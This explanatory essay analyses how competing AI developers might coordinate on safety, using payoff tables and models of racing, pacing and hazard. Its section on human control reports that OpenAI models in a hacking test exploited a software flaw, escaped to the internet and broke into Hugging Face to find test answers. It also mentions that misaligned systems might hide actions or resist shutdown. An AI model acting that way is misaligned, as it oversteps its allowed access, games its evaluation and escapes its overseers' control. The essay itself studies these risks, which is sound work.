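# Coordination on safety between competing AI developers, and whether it can work when the leader does not care about human control

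## What are AI developers asked to coordinate on, and what does human control cost them?

Coordination on safety between AI developers means that companies competing to build the most capable AI agree to follow a shared rule, because none of them would follow it alone. The rule may cover how much they spend on safety research, which tests a model must pass before release, or how fast they build the next one. The problem is similar to overfishing, where each crew gains by catching a little more but all of them lose when everyone does it. With AI, the risk is that people might lose the ability to control the systems the companies build.

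### The companies and the distance between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that match or nearly match the most capable in existence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a chess program, which performs one. In late 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hold most of the top places in the public rankings. Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek are among the best-placed Chinese developers. The leader is the developer with the most capable AI at a given time, and the developers behind it are followers.

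Which company leads depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which covers coding, science, office work and general knowledge (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It scores 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). Anthropic and OpenAI are level on the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests (Parekh, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, 2026). Users who vote blind on the website Arena prefer Google's models, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. The top three models on GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks, come from three different companies (Artificial Analysis, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*).

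| Ranking, autumn 2026 | Best model of each leading company |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Anthropic 65, OpenAI 62, Google 60 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Anthropic and OpenAI, about 174 each |
| Arena (users' votes) | Google 1,527, Meta 1,511, Anthropic 1,506 |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | Anthropic 1,866, Meta 1,857, Moonshot 1,856 |

The Chinese company Moonshot is level with the best American companies on GDPval-AA, where the differences are smaller than the margin of error. But on the Intelligence Index, the same Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader in late October, according to the announcement of version 5 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

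Leads are also short. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by 166 to 164; by late November the two were level. Revenue has also shifted quickly. OpenAI took in almost three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, but Mint's *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* gives 2026 forecasts of $53 billion for Anthropic and $35 billion for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. A three-month delay to a model is therefore about as long as the longest lead since GPT-4's.

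None of these rankings covers unreleased models. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an internal measure on which an unreleased model is ahead of everything the company sells. Parekh points out that each company computes that measure on its own data, so outsiders cannot use it to tell which company is ahead.

### Human control and its loss

Human control means that people can still correct, restrain or shut down AI systems and decide what to use them for. Loss of control means that people can no longer do this and cannot regain the ability, and it is this permanence that separates it from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, which The Decoder summarises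 in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Nobody was restraining the models for a while, but people later worked out what had happened and could act on it, so this was a lapse in human control, well short of a loss of control.

Researchers worry about a permanent version because training does not reliably give a model the goals its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could see the difference during training. Researchers call this kind of mismatch misalignment.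 A far more capable misaligned system could hide what it is doing or resist shutdown to keep pursuing the wrong goal.

It is unclear how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of it, and that there was too little evidence to say how the tendencies of these systems would carry over to stronger ones. Even the newest models have clear limits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Developers can therefore disagree in good faith about how much to give up for human control.

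### The safety cost

The safety cost is the money, computing power, time or performance that a developer gives up to keep its systems under human control. Many researchers call it the alignment tax. Developers spend computing power on having one AI system check another's work, and time on testing before a release. They give up performance when they deny an agent internet access or the authority to make payments, because the agent can then do less for its user.

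A small example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a test called GDPx, against 9.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The research firm SemiAnalysis traced much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has little faith in such scores and considers the model misaligned in other respects. Still, asking first helps people stay in control, though it can delay the work. If an agent asks at six in the evening whether it may alter a patient's record, and the only person who can answer arrives at nine the next morning, the work stops for fifteen hours, while a rival's agent that does not ask finishes overnight.

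Some of the work that keeps AI under control earns back its cost, because customers will pay for a model that does what they meant. Most of the reactions to Astra that thezvi collected were negative, largely because the model so often misjudges what its user wanted, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to prioritize making the next models nicer to work with. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a remote disaster, and the cost of that protection is the one that matters for coordination. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to come under pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop.

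### Research, standards and speed

Developers could agree to take on more of the burden of safety in three ways. They could spend more on safety research, such as methods for detecting misalignment and for supervising systems that work faster than any person can follow. They could meet common safety standards, with every company applying the same tests and safeguards before it trains or releases a model. Or they could develop more slowly so that safety work can keep up. People in the field call this pacing, as opposed to racing, which means developing at full speed.

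An agreement on safety research doesn't require a company to slow down or to use what its researchers discover. A company could double its safety budget and speed up development in the same year. More funding doesn't guarantee results either, because how to align AI in general is still an unsolved scientific problem.

Common standards govern what a company does with each model, but a company that meets them quickly may race as before. The standards also depend on reliable tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed and a model can pass when it should fail. Companies also currently share few rules. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but each framework describes that company's own plans, and most such measures are voluntary.

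Slowing development gives companies more time but does not determine how they use it. A company might use six extra months to make its models cheaper. It might also keep running its existing models with poor safeguards, because a limit on the speed of development does not apply to them.

These kinds of coordination also differ in what companies must give up. Safety research takes money and chips, and the leading companies have a great deal of money. Mint, for example, put the expected proceeds of Anthropic's share sale in November at $90 billion. Standards add some time to the development of every model. Slowing down puts a company's lead at risk, since no company has held first place for long. A company can therefore be sincere both when it signs up to joint research and when it refuses to slow down.

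### Two ways to describe the race

Whether an agreement holds depends on what each company would gain by breaking it. Game theorists set this out in a table of payoffs. In this example, companies A and B can each either restrain themselves, which means paying the safety cost, or cut safety. The payoffs are fictitious, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

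| | B restrains | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cutting, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B cuts. The same is true for B, so both cut and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had restrained. This is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. A promise to restrain does not help by itself, because each company gets one more point by breaking it.

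The game becomes a stag hunt if just one payoff changes, so that cutting safety while the other company restrains itself is worth 2 instead of 4. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

**Stag hunt**

| | B restrains | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
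| **A cuts safety** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2) and better to cut if B cuts (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both cut, and both companies prefer the first. Doubt about whether the other will restrain can keep them from reaching it. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more likely than not to restrain.

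A company's estimate of the danger can determine whether it faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 5, loss of control is worth 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. If a company sees a 20% chance that cutting safety alone will end in loss of control, it values that move at 4 (80% of 5) and is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it puts the chance at 60%, it values the move at 2 and is in a stag hunt. The dividing line is 40%, where cutting safety alone is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint.

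Much of the dispute over coordination is about which of these tables the AI race resembles, and some of the evidence fits both. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies declared that every company faces pressure not to slow down on its own, in a statement reported by The Decoder. That is true in either game, because a company that restrains itself alone gets 0. It would be more informative to know what a company would do if it were certain that its rivals were holding back. If it would hold back too, it needs only reassurance. If it would race ahead, it will restrain itself only if something changes its payoffs, such as a legal penalty or the prospect of later retaliation by its rivals.

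In both tables, though, loss of control is bad for the company that causes it, so the company must weigh that risk against the prize. Most proposals for coordination likewise assume that every participant would rather keep human control, but the leader may not. It may think the danger negligible, accept it for the sake of the prize, want control for itself alone, or be content for AI to take over, a position that thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls "handoverism" and rejects. If the leader is indifferent, meaning that it does not see loss of human control as bad in itself, even a high chance of that loss does not necessarily lower the value of cutting safety from 5 to 2. The question is whether coordination can still work with such a leader, and what the other developers and governments could do if it cannot.

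## Why do rivals who all want to keep control invest too little in it?

Companies that all fear losing control of AI must still weigh that risk against the risk of losing the race. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this choice, and in most of them the companies end up with less safety than they themselves want.

### A leader and a follower

The simplest model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several companies race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number representing its talent, money and other resources, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A company's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster. The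 losers' safety levels don't affect that risk, because only the winner's AI is used.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the company's enmity, which is Armstrong and colleagues' term for how much it minds a rival winning. A company with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Loss of control would count as a disaster, and no company prefers it to losing the race.

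Suppose a leader has a capability of 1 and a follower has 0.7, so the lead is 0.3. Each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses full safety, its score is 0, and the follower can beat it with any safety level below 0.7. A safety level just under 0.7 gives the follower almost a 70% chance of a prize worth 1, so overtaking is worth about 0.7. Staying behind is worth only 0.5, so the follower overtakes.

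The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety level. To win, the follower must always set its level at least 0.3 below the leader's, so overtaking becomes more dangerous as the leader's level falls.

| Leader's safety level | Value to the follower of overtaking | Value to the follower of staying behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

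The leader settles at 0.6, the highest level at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking. Going lower would add danger for no benefit, since the leader already wins. The same reasoning gives a general formula. Write *s* for the leader's safety level, Δ for its lead and *e* for enmity. Overtaking is worth *s* − Δ to the follower, and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The two are equal when

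*s* = Δ / *e*

and the leader chooses full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. In the example, 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The follower never wins in this example, but its presence creates a 40% chance of disaster. The leader can expect 0.6 and the follower 0.3, while full safety on both sides would have given them 1 and 0.5. The leader would keep an agreement on full safety, but the follower would break it to get 0.7 instead of 0.5.

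A larger lead or a lower enmity makes the leader safer. With the same lead of 0.3, an enmity of 1 lowers its safety level to 0.3, and an enmity of 0.3 or less allows full safety. If the two companies are exactly tied, the formula gives a safety level of 0, which makes disaster certain. That extreme result comes from the assumption that the slightest advantage always decides the race.

Enmity can be high without any ill will, simply because the winner takes nearly everything, and companies can lower it by agreeing to share. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a pledge by every company to give away a large part of any enormous profit from AI. If each company in the example pledges half and values a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents, winning is worth 0.8 instead of 1, and a rival's win is worth 0.55. A rival's win is then 31% as bad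 as a disaster, down from 50%, and the leader can raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.96 and still win. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner with that much money might also have the power to obstruct the courts and keep what it pledged.

### What the rivals know

Companies may not know how far apart they are in capability. To study this, Armstrong and colleagues draw each company's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill counts for more than cutting corners. They compare companies that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with companies that know only their own and companies that know everyone's. The percentages in the table are for two companies and are calculated from the paper's formulas, in which *n* is the number of companies and *x* is a company's own capability.

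| What each company knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 and μ is 2 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 and μ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / *en* | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | Δ / *e* | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when companies know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A company that does not know where it stands has little reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race, while two companies that know they are almost level can be sure that it will. If companies do know their own capability, whether it is safer for them to know their rivals' as well depends on the circumstances. It is safer when enmity is low and skill differs little, as in the last column.

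Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, states race for a dangerous technology, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how much luck affects the outcome. At a decisiveness of 1, a state ahead by 0.3 wins 57% of the time, and at 10 it wins 95% of the time. They find that when states learn their rivals' capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The harmful effect is larger only if decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

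The race to build the atomic bomb was driven partly by ignorance of a rival's progress. The United States did not know how far Germany had come, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this uncertainty as one reason the Americans put development ahead of safety. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Public rankings from late 2026 show the leading AI companies close together. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close race is dangerous, but less so if luck matters a lot. Leads have been short since 2024, which could be a sign of luck or of followers who learn quickly.

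A close race is not always the most dangerous one, however. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states choose whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower does not use the technology unless it catches up. But a highly hostile and fairly capable follower will take the risk even while it is behind, and the danger to everyone then falls if it catches up. Helping a follower can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much it minds losing.

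### More companies, less safety

In most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding companies makes a disaster more likely, because the best two are then usually closer together. Suppose all companies know each other's capabilities, capabilities lie between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5. With two companies, the average lead is a third and the chance of disaster is 42%. With five, the average lead is a sixth and the chance is 67%. The exception is a race in which each company knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. There, only weak companies cut safety, and a weak company is unlikely to beat four others.

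*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, companies divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, each company devotes a larger share of its resources to speed.

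They also find that above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect to be worse off once AGI arrives. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the company that builds AGI gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, that every company loses 10 if there is one, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. Even the winner can then expect −2 (40% of 10, minus 60% of 10). But a company that leaves the field to one rival can expect −6, since it faces the same danger with no chance of the gain. If it competes with an even chance of winning, it can expect −4, so it competes, although both companies would be better off if nobody built AGI.

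This may be why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while they keep building. A rule that also binds their rivals could leave them better off. The model also complicates proposals to slow the race by limiting companies' access to chips. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner in the model, but in a market with few companies they can also make it safer, because each company then has enough to invest in safety as well as speed. In a market above the critical size, more resources increase the danger.

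### How fast the companies go

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a single choice and leave out time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models companies that choose their speed. In the model, three companies go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes its models stronger. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 5% to safety research and 50% to capability research.

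Hazard is the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a chance of about 11%. In Gan's model, part of the hazard comes from running a powerful model, and part from training a more powerful one whose behavior nobody knows yet. Both parts grow as AI becomes more capable. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers both at every later stage. One year of research at the usual 5% share cuts the hazard from then on to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. A company that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also spends longer there.

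A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys them all. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of some value and one of them also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early raises a company's chance of winning the prize, from 33% when all three are level to 55% when it is a year ahead of both rivals.

When each company chooses its own speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan chooses the share that gives the companies the highest joint payoff and leaves out losses to anyone else, so 69 months is what the companies themselves would want if they could bind each other. (One company that adopts the slow pace alone achieves only about a quarter of the reduction in risk.)

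The common rule would leave 0.06% of computing power for capability research. Capabilities would still advance, because Gan assumes each company's computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months a company has almost 2,900 times as much as it started with, and 0.06% of that is more than its original stock. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best share for capability research is 7.7%. The period then lasts 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

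### The contest and the hazard externality

Gan attributes the difference between 18 and 69 months to the contest for the prize and to the hazard externality, which is the danger a company creates for others and therefore leaves out of its decision. With three equal companies, a company's rivals would bear two thirds of the three companies' losses from a catastrophe.

Each of these raises the cut in hazard needed to make one more month of delay worthwhile. As a group, the three companies lose only a month's interest on their future profits by delaying a month, which Gan sets at 0.25%. They don't risk losing the prize, since one of them will win it anyway. A company that decides alone loses the same 0.25%, plus another 2.5% because its odds of winning fall, for a total of 2.75%. But it counts only a third of the harm that its speed does to the group, so it will not wait unless the cut in hazard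 is three times that total, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the group would require.

| What makes the companies hurry | Cut in hazard needed to accept one more month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest alone | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality alone | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
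| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates; the other figures are in the paper.)

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. That is a drop of 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69 points that a common rule would save. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest after that saves the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the total. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. When a company counts only a third of the harm, every reason to hurry carries three times the weight, and the prize is the largest of those reasons.

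The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Removing the contest then closes 69% of the gap if the contest is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%. The hazard externality therefore accounts for more of the gap here than the contest does.

All of these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which relied on its own judgment. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to whatever value produces that result after accounting for interest and the hazard externality. Nobody has measured how much a month's head start in AI is worth.

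If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes companies settle on a 50% research share. A short takeoff packs the danger into fewer months, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure and waiting is less useful. The same is true if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because interest and the hazard externality alone then push companies past 50%. This limit is close to the 5 to 10% risk that the median AI researcher gives in surveys Gan cites, although the chance at full speed should be higher than such general estimates. Companies still race in both cases, but the model no longer explains their speed in the same way.

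The case for slowing down depends on the assumption that time makes AI safer. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model the racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not make them. Companies in the model also cannot change their research share along the way, as real ones might after falling behind. Gan leaves out the income they earn from customers during the takeoff, which is one ordinary reason to put computing power into something other than research.

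### Why more safety spending does not slow the race

Gan's model also gives a rough idea of what an agreement on safety research alone could achieve. If every company has to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the race falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. If the companies also follow a common rule on speed, it falls to 4.1%.

Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half only doubles when its computing power quadruples. With a 25% safety share, the companies therefore use five times as much computing power for safety as before, but learn only about 1.6 times as fast.

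They also respond by racing harder. Better safety research reduces the remaining hazard, so at racing speed another month of delay removes slightly less of it, while the reward for arriving early is unchanged. The companies raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which is all the safety rule leaves them, and stop serving customers. By Gan's formula, this shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 16. The companies learn 1.6 times as fast as before, so they gain as much safety knowledge in those 16 months as they would have in 26 at the old rate. The common rule on speed gives them 69 months to learn, even if they devote no more to safety than before.

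The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive instead of better funded. If each month of research yielded 25% more knowledge and the companies kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In their model, a safety improvement can even increase the danger when it leads rivals to use the riskiest technology, which they had previously avoided.

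In Gan's model, the extra safety spending lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, which would be a large reduction if the numbers were right. But a common rule on speed lowers it by 69 points with no extra safety spending. Once that rule is in place, raising the safety share to 25% lowers the remaining risk only from 5.8% to 4.1%. Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before because it covers safety audits but not speed.

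### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that the companies could reach the slow pace without a rule on speed if each published all of its capability findings immediately. All three would then always work from the same knowledge. A company that did more research would bring its rivals' arrival forward as much as its own, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

Making findings public also removes the hazard externality. When findings are secret, a company that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a third of the harm to the group. When findings are public, its extra research gives all three companies a third of the progress, and adds a third of the hazard, that would result if they all sped up. Because benefit and hazard shrink in the same proportion, the company faces the same choice as the group and prefers the same slow pace.

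Sharing findings this way is different from letting inspectors see how much computing power a company spends on safety, which gives rivals no new findings. It also discloses much more than companies do when they release a model to the public. A company that waits six months to publish gets a six-month head start, which brings back part of the contest. Published findings would also reach competitors abroad, whom Gan leaves out of the model. Gan also doesn't explain why companies would publish. If two of them share everything they learn, the third can use all of it, keep its own best results secret and pull ahead.

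## When can rivals hold each other to restraint without a government?

In Gan's model, each company sets its speed once and cannot react to its rivals. Real companies watch each other for years, and one that cuts safety today can expect its rivals to respond. That expectation can be enough to restrain all of them, even without an outside authority to enforce anything.

The simplest case is the earlier prisoner's dilemma, played again every year. Each company makes a conditional commitment, promising to hold back for as long as the other does. If one cuts safety, the other will do the same forever. A company that cheats gains 1 point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Cheating brings no net gain if next year's points count for at least a third as much as this year's.

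*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) applies the general form of this condition to AI developers. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem that assumes everyone sees every breach, although Young assumes elsewhere that audits miss one in five. A game with the same payoffs every round also leaves out two important features of AI: capabilities accumulate from year to year, and a catastrophe would end the game for everyone.

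### Two companies and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), includes both features. In their model, two companies choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the total of its past progress, so a pause leaves it unchanged. Each company sees the other's capability and can respond at once.

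A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than full speed and does not depend on what the companies do. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, both companies face a hazard, which may grow as the gap widens. A pause does not end this hazard until the threshold catches up, because the models that created it still exist.

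A catastrophe ends the profits of both companies for good. Until then, a company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together. Pacing here means that when both companies are at the threshold, they rise with it at speed *g*.

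### Three ranges of hazard

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each company's choice is its best reply in every possible situation, including one where a company has already pulled ahead. They find that the result depends on two cutoffs.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
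- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

For example, suppose α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The discount rate, which measures how much less the companies value later profits, is 3 per period. The cutoffs are then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. The model does not fix the length of a period. If a period is ten years, the companies value profits a year away about a quarter less than profits today, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year.

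The lower cutoff comes from comparing what each business is worth when both companies pace and when both race. If they pace, profits grow at a rate of 0.5 per period and there is no hazard, so each business is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its current profit per period. If they race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would, so each business is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + hazard) times its current profit per period.

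| Hazard per period | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

The upper cutoff comes from the case where the leader's rival always races. In each period that the leader stays on the threshold instead of racing, it gives up half a unit of capability. With an α of 2, this lowers its profit at a rate of 1, so the leader gains from slowing down only if the hazard it avoids is greater than 1. If the rival slows down too, the leader avoids the loss of 0.5 that half a unit of the rival's progress would have caused. Slowing down then lowers the leader's profit at a net rate of only 0.5, which is the lower cutoff.

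A company exactly level with a racing rival cannot avoid the hazard by slowing down, because the rival will pass the threshold anyway. Universal racing fails above the upper cutoff because a leader would do better by slowing down for a while.

The middle range is a stag hunt. Both companies prefer that both pace, but each races if it expects the other to. In the low range, both companies are better off if both race than if both pace, at least by their own accounts, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma. The companies in this model therefore end up in a race they both regret only in the worse equilibrium of the middle range. This result is much more hopeful than Gan's, mainly because the companies can respond to each other immediately.

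The cutoffs stay the same if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh convert the growing hazard into the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable, then compare that constant hazard with the two cutoffs.

### The threat of renewed racing

The companies stay on the threshold because they know a race will follow if either of them speeds up. In one version of the threat, both companies pace as long as neither has departed from the plan, and race forever afterwards. With a hazard of 0.9, breaking away reduces the value of a company's business from 0.4 to 0.345. The company doesn't gain a lead, because its rival starts racing at the same moment.

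A threat works only if the company making it would want to carry it out. A company would want to carry out a threat to race up to the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. In a milder response, the company that has fallen behind races only until it catches up, and then both pace again. This also works, and it remains credible at higher hazards.

Fudenberg and Koh show that two companies that start level at the threshold can sustain lasting pacing if they value it at least as much as mutual racing. If they value it less, no threat can sustain it. For example, with a hazard of 0.3, either company can secure at least 0.435 by racing, whatever its rival does, so it will not accept pacing worth 0.4. Threats are also less effective if companies can hide their progress, because a company that cheats can then build a lead before its rival responds.

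In the middle range, one developer still has to slow down first. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that sits on the threshold while the follower is 0.1 units of capability behind. The numbers are the same as in the example above, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader's business is worth 0.3448 if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the follower catches up and the follower then races on. So the leader prefers to race if it is sure the follower will.

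But the leader may not be sure what the follower will do. By the same formulas, slowing down is worth 0.370 if the follower starts pacing once it has caught up. The leader risks losing 0.005 for the chance of gaining 0.025, so slowing down has the higher expected value if the leader thinks the follower is more than about 17% likely to join in. The leader can risk little by slowing down first when the follower is close behind and the leader can resume racing as soon as the follower fails to join in.

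### When safety lies too far behind

Companies that would pace on the threshold may still race if they are already far above it, because they would have to stop and wait for safety to catch up. During the wait, they would lose growth while the hazard continued. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two companies at the same level both prefer to race if the wait is longer than 0.12 periods, or about 15 months if a period is ten years. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is about 22 months.

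A large lead can also prevent pacing, because a leader that slows down lets the follower catch up and loses the profit from being ahead. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold will slow down only if the follower needs less than about 0.6 periods (six years) to catch up. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down however large its lead is.

Pacing is therefore easier to begin before the most capable AI passes the threshold than afterwards. Although both companies in the model know exactly where the threshold lies, nobody can measure it in practice, and two companies that estimate it differently will disagree about whether it is time to slow down.

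Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.45, which previously left racing as the only lasting outcome, now rules out universal racing. Gan, by contrast, finds that racing companies respond to better safety research by going even faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better safety research raises the speed at which companies can advance without danger, so they give up less by pacing. These results could both be right about different dangers, since Gan assumes some hazard always remains and Fudenberg and Koh assume there is none below the threshold.

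Stronger rivalry can also help sustain restraint, because two companies whose advances mostly cancel out have little to gain from racing together. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, so that a company loses almost as much from its rival's progress as it gains from its own, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The upper cutoff does not change, so racing also remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1.

### What the companies want

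Neither company in this model cares about human control or about people. Each maximizes its profit, and a catastrophe matters to it only because it ends that profit. Rivals can therefore restrain each other without good intentions, although Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the losses to society. Restraint does require each company to expect that a catastrophe would ruin it, and a developer that is indifferent to loss of control may not expect this.

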